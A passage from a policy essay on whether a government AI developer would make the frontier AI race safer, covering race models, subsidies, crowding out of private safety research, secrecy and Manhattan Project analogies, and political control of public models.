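| Two private, one fully cautious public | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |
| One private, one fully cautious public | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |

Adding a public team that behaves like any other competitor makes everyone less safe. Adding a fully cautious one changes almost nothing, because the two private teams still race each other and the public team rarely wins. Converting one of the two private teams into a fully cautious public team cuts the risk by about three-quarters. The remaining private team also becomes safer, because it already has a large advantage over its slower rival. Cutting safety further would gain it little and endanger a prize it will probably win anyway.

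This favours taking over a company rather than founding a new one, but only if the public team takes full precautions. NASA and the Tennessee Valley Authority show that state ownership doesn't guarantee such precautions. A converted team that still had to win would leave the risk at 50%.

A public team could also commit itself not to lead, for example by never training a model more capable than the best private one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that can't finish first doesn't reduce the others' chances of winning, so it doesn't affect their choices. This commitment removes the danger of an extra competitor, but it also prevents the public team from calming the race by competing. The team could influence other developers only through its example, its disclosures or the terms on which it offers its models.

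Such a commitment would be hard to keep politically. Leicht points out that even private companies near the frontier don't seem to see a business case for being second-best, and that xAI now rents its computing power to Anthropic. The essay *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump's declaration that America "is going to win" the AI race. A new public developer would start behind, and if it had a mandate to win, it would have to catch up. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, trailing players were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

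### Subsidies that help one developer

A government might fund computing power without founding its own developer, or supply its developer with computing power for less than rivals pay. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how such subsidies affect safety. In their model, teams buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A system that performs better can be harder to make safe.

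Cheap public computing for everyone could make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose a subsidy lets every team quadruple the computing power it spends on both safety and performance, and that this doubles what it achieves in each. If doubling performance makes safety four times as hard to achieve, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half, because the extra safety work doubles them but the stronger system divides them by four. If doubling performance makes safety only about 1.4 times as hard, the odds rise by about 40%. Nobody knows which case describes frontier models.

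Jensen and colleagues found that when higher performance makes safety much harder, a small subsidy to one team reduces overall safety because it intensifies the race. A very large subsidy increases safety, because the other teams can no longer compete and the favoured team can be careful without falling behind. The worst case would be a public developer with enough money to worry private companies but not enough to pull clearly ahead. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the assumption that teams want only to win. A government that also wanted the most powerful model for its own sake might keep pushing for performance at the expense of safety.

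Jensen and colleagues also found that helping a somewhat more cautious team often makes the race less safe. The other team cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious team's own safety work may not make up for it. This finding does not apply to a team that cares only about safety. They tested their claims by computer on many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them, so they may have missed exceptions.

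Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they favour speed more as their number grows. But they also find that "cautious public entry" can make society better off in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The model also predicts that when one company credibly commits to going slower, its rivals do too.

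The two results are compatible because the public teams have different aims. Jensen and colleagues' cautious team still wants to win, so its rivals have more reason to fear it than a team bound to put safety first. The public developer's mandate is therefore the most important safeguard against racing. A law could forbid the developer to shorten a safety test because a competitor is about to release a model, and could stop the government from judging the developer's managers by how its models rank.

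Even with such a mandate, one developer's restraint has limited influence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals only partly slow down, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

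### Crowding out private safety research

A public developer could also lead private companies to do less safety work. If it publishes good safety research, companies may use that research and cut their own, as in Tsoy's model of shared safety training. They might also rely on the public developer to discover what goes wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experiments. Such a delay could be good for safety, unless the company also assumed that the public developer had already done the testing.

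A public developer would also compete with private companies for people and processors. If it hired 100 safety researchers, 60 of them from private safety teams, those 60 might do more useful work at the public developer, but they could no longer question release decisions from inside companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Taking processors from private companies is less clearly harmful, because it would slow their work on capability as well as safety.

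Economists have studied crowding out in research generally, though not in AI safety. In a 2000 review, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found that public research money replaced private spending in about a third of the studies they examined. In a more recent and more encouraging study, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries across rich countries and estimated that a 10% rise in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5–6%. Much of the variation they used came from defence budgets, which change for political reasons rather than because an industry has become more promising.

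Some of the extra money governments spend on research goes into higher pay instead of more research. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that federal research spending raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, and concluded that ignoring this could exaggerate the spending's benefits by 30–50%. For example, if a research budget grows by 10% but pay rises by 3%, the money buys only about 7% more work. The problem would probably be worse in frontier AI, where few people have the necessary skills and companies already compete fiercely for them.

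These studies count all research together, which is a serious limitation here. A company could respond to a public programme of safety research by moving its own staff from safety to capability while spending more on research overall. A study of total spending would count this as a success even though the company's safety work had shrunk.

A government could reduce this problem by sharing its safety data, computing power or staff only with companies that maintained their own safety budgets. Some American education grants have a similar rule, requiring states to maintain their own spending on schools so that federal money adds to it rather than replacing it. An auditor would have to check what each company counted as safety, since companies would have a reason to relabel other work as safety. The public developer could also ease the competition for staff by paying for doctoral and training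 places several years before it needed the graduates.

### Secrecy and a Manhattan Project for AI

A public developer sets an example only if companies can see what it does. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes the recommendation and argues against it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes a forecast that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

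The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no private competitors to influence. A 1946 law then made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default and gave the government a monopoly on the materials. Private companies took part as contractors under the government's security rules. An AI project like this would probably need OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as contractors too. Much of what they now publish about their most capable models could become secret, so the project could reduce the companies' transparency as well as its own.

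The Manhattan Project also shows how a race can continue after the original reason for it is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues carried on.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for such a race undermines itself. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give a country a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, then rival states would have reason to fear the project enough to risk war. They also argue that a race would increase the danger of losing control of the technology and would weaken liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

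Leaders who think second place would be a catastrophe have little reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which countries see coming second as infinitely bad and dismantle safeguards to move faster. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to have a robust public debate about the risks.

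Secrecy can also undermine mutual restraint between developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, so if the danger is great enough, they can hold each other to a safe pace without a government. This is harder when a company can hide its progress. If its rival is moving at half speed, a company that secretly moves at full speed gains half a month of progress every month. If the rival notices after one month, the lead is about two weeks of full-speed work, and if it notices after six months, the lead is three months. Fudenberg and Koh think their model of companies may also apply to the United States and China.

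Supporters of a state project could answer that some secrecy is unavoidable. A public developer near the frontier would have to protect its model's weights and its findings on biological weapons. If a hostile country really were about to build superintelligence, a government might also accept more risk to get there first. These are reasons to keep particular facts secret, but they do not justify hiding how long a test took, how many incidents occurred or who approved a release.

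American space policy offers a partial solution. A 1958 law created NASA as a civilian agency, left work mainly for defence to the military, and required NASA to share information about its activities as widely as practicable. A public AI developer could similarly be required to share information about its work and to leave military systems to a separate organisation. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could decide what to withhold, because the developer's managers would be tempted to classify their mistakes.

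A public developer's duty to publish should begin with safety methods and test results. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published its discoveries about capability, the race would slow to the pace that coordination would produce, because no company could get ahead. But if only the public developer published, private companies could add its discoveries to their own secret ones and move faster. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes keeping capability research private and publishing research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

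A state that wants to avoid an international race may not need its own project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies develop AGI within a framework defined by the government, and that people around the world be encouraged to buy shares in them. Shared ownership would reduce hostility between teams (e in Armstrong and colleagues' model), because the losers of the race would still get part of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by companies to share very large profits. If such arrangements halved hostility in the earlier example with three teams that know nobody's capability, the risk would fall from 67% to 33%. However, the winner's government might keep the military advantage even if shareholders shared the money.

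### Political control of models and their users

Besides objecting on competition grounds, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that the history of government control over important technologies, especially those for communication, shows dangers for speech and for freedom in general. A chatbot can influence what millions of people read about an election, a war or a minister's record. A government that owned one could change its answers or deny access to organisations it disliked.

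Small equity stakes might also give politicians some of this power. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick describes OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion, as the price of avoiding attacks by President Trump. He offers no evidence of such a bargain. But a company that gave up shares to win a president's favour might also adjust its model's answers to keep that favour.

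Governments can do much of this without owning anything. Chinese rules from 2023 require private generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic showed that officials could also cut off a private model's users. Thierer's argument therefore also applies to regulation and government purchasing, although he prefers general rules to ownership. Ownership does remove one protection, since a state laboratory normally can't refuse an order or challenge it in court as a private company can.

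A partisan public model could harm private practice in two ways. Companies that wanted government contracts might copy its answers. Others might see its safety practices, such as longer testing, as partisan too and reject them because of who was promoting them. The second outcome seems more likely in a country as divided as the United States.

Supporters of public AI can point to independent governance, which public universities and broadcasters already use. Apertus is one working example, because universities run it and its developers published the charter that guides its answers on contested questions. But in the United States, a legal ban on interference did little to protect the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which depended on Congress for money. A 1967 law barred federal officials from controlling the content of public broadcasting, and Congress usually approved the corporation's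 funding two years in advance. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved, and within weeks the corporation announced that it would close.

A stronger design would combine several protections. Board members could serve long, overlapping terms, and a court could review any dismissal. The law could require the developer to publish the instructions that shape its model's answers, record every change, and serve all lawful users on the same terms. Open weights would let outsiders keep using an earlier version if a new government altered the model. In a consortium of states, no government could order such a change alone.

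Funding is the hardest part of making a public developer independent of politicians. An endowment that spends 4% of its value each year would need $25 billion to support an annual budget of $1 billion. A rich country could pay that once and give up its yearly control over the budget. But the frontier project that Leicht imagines would cost about $125 billion a year, which would require an endowment of more than $3 trillion at the same spending rate. A developer that aims to lead will therefore have to keep asking politicians for money, while one that is content to follow could be much more independent of them.
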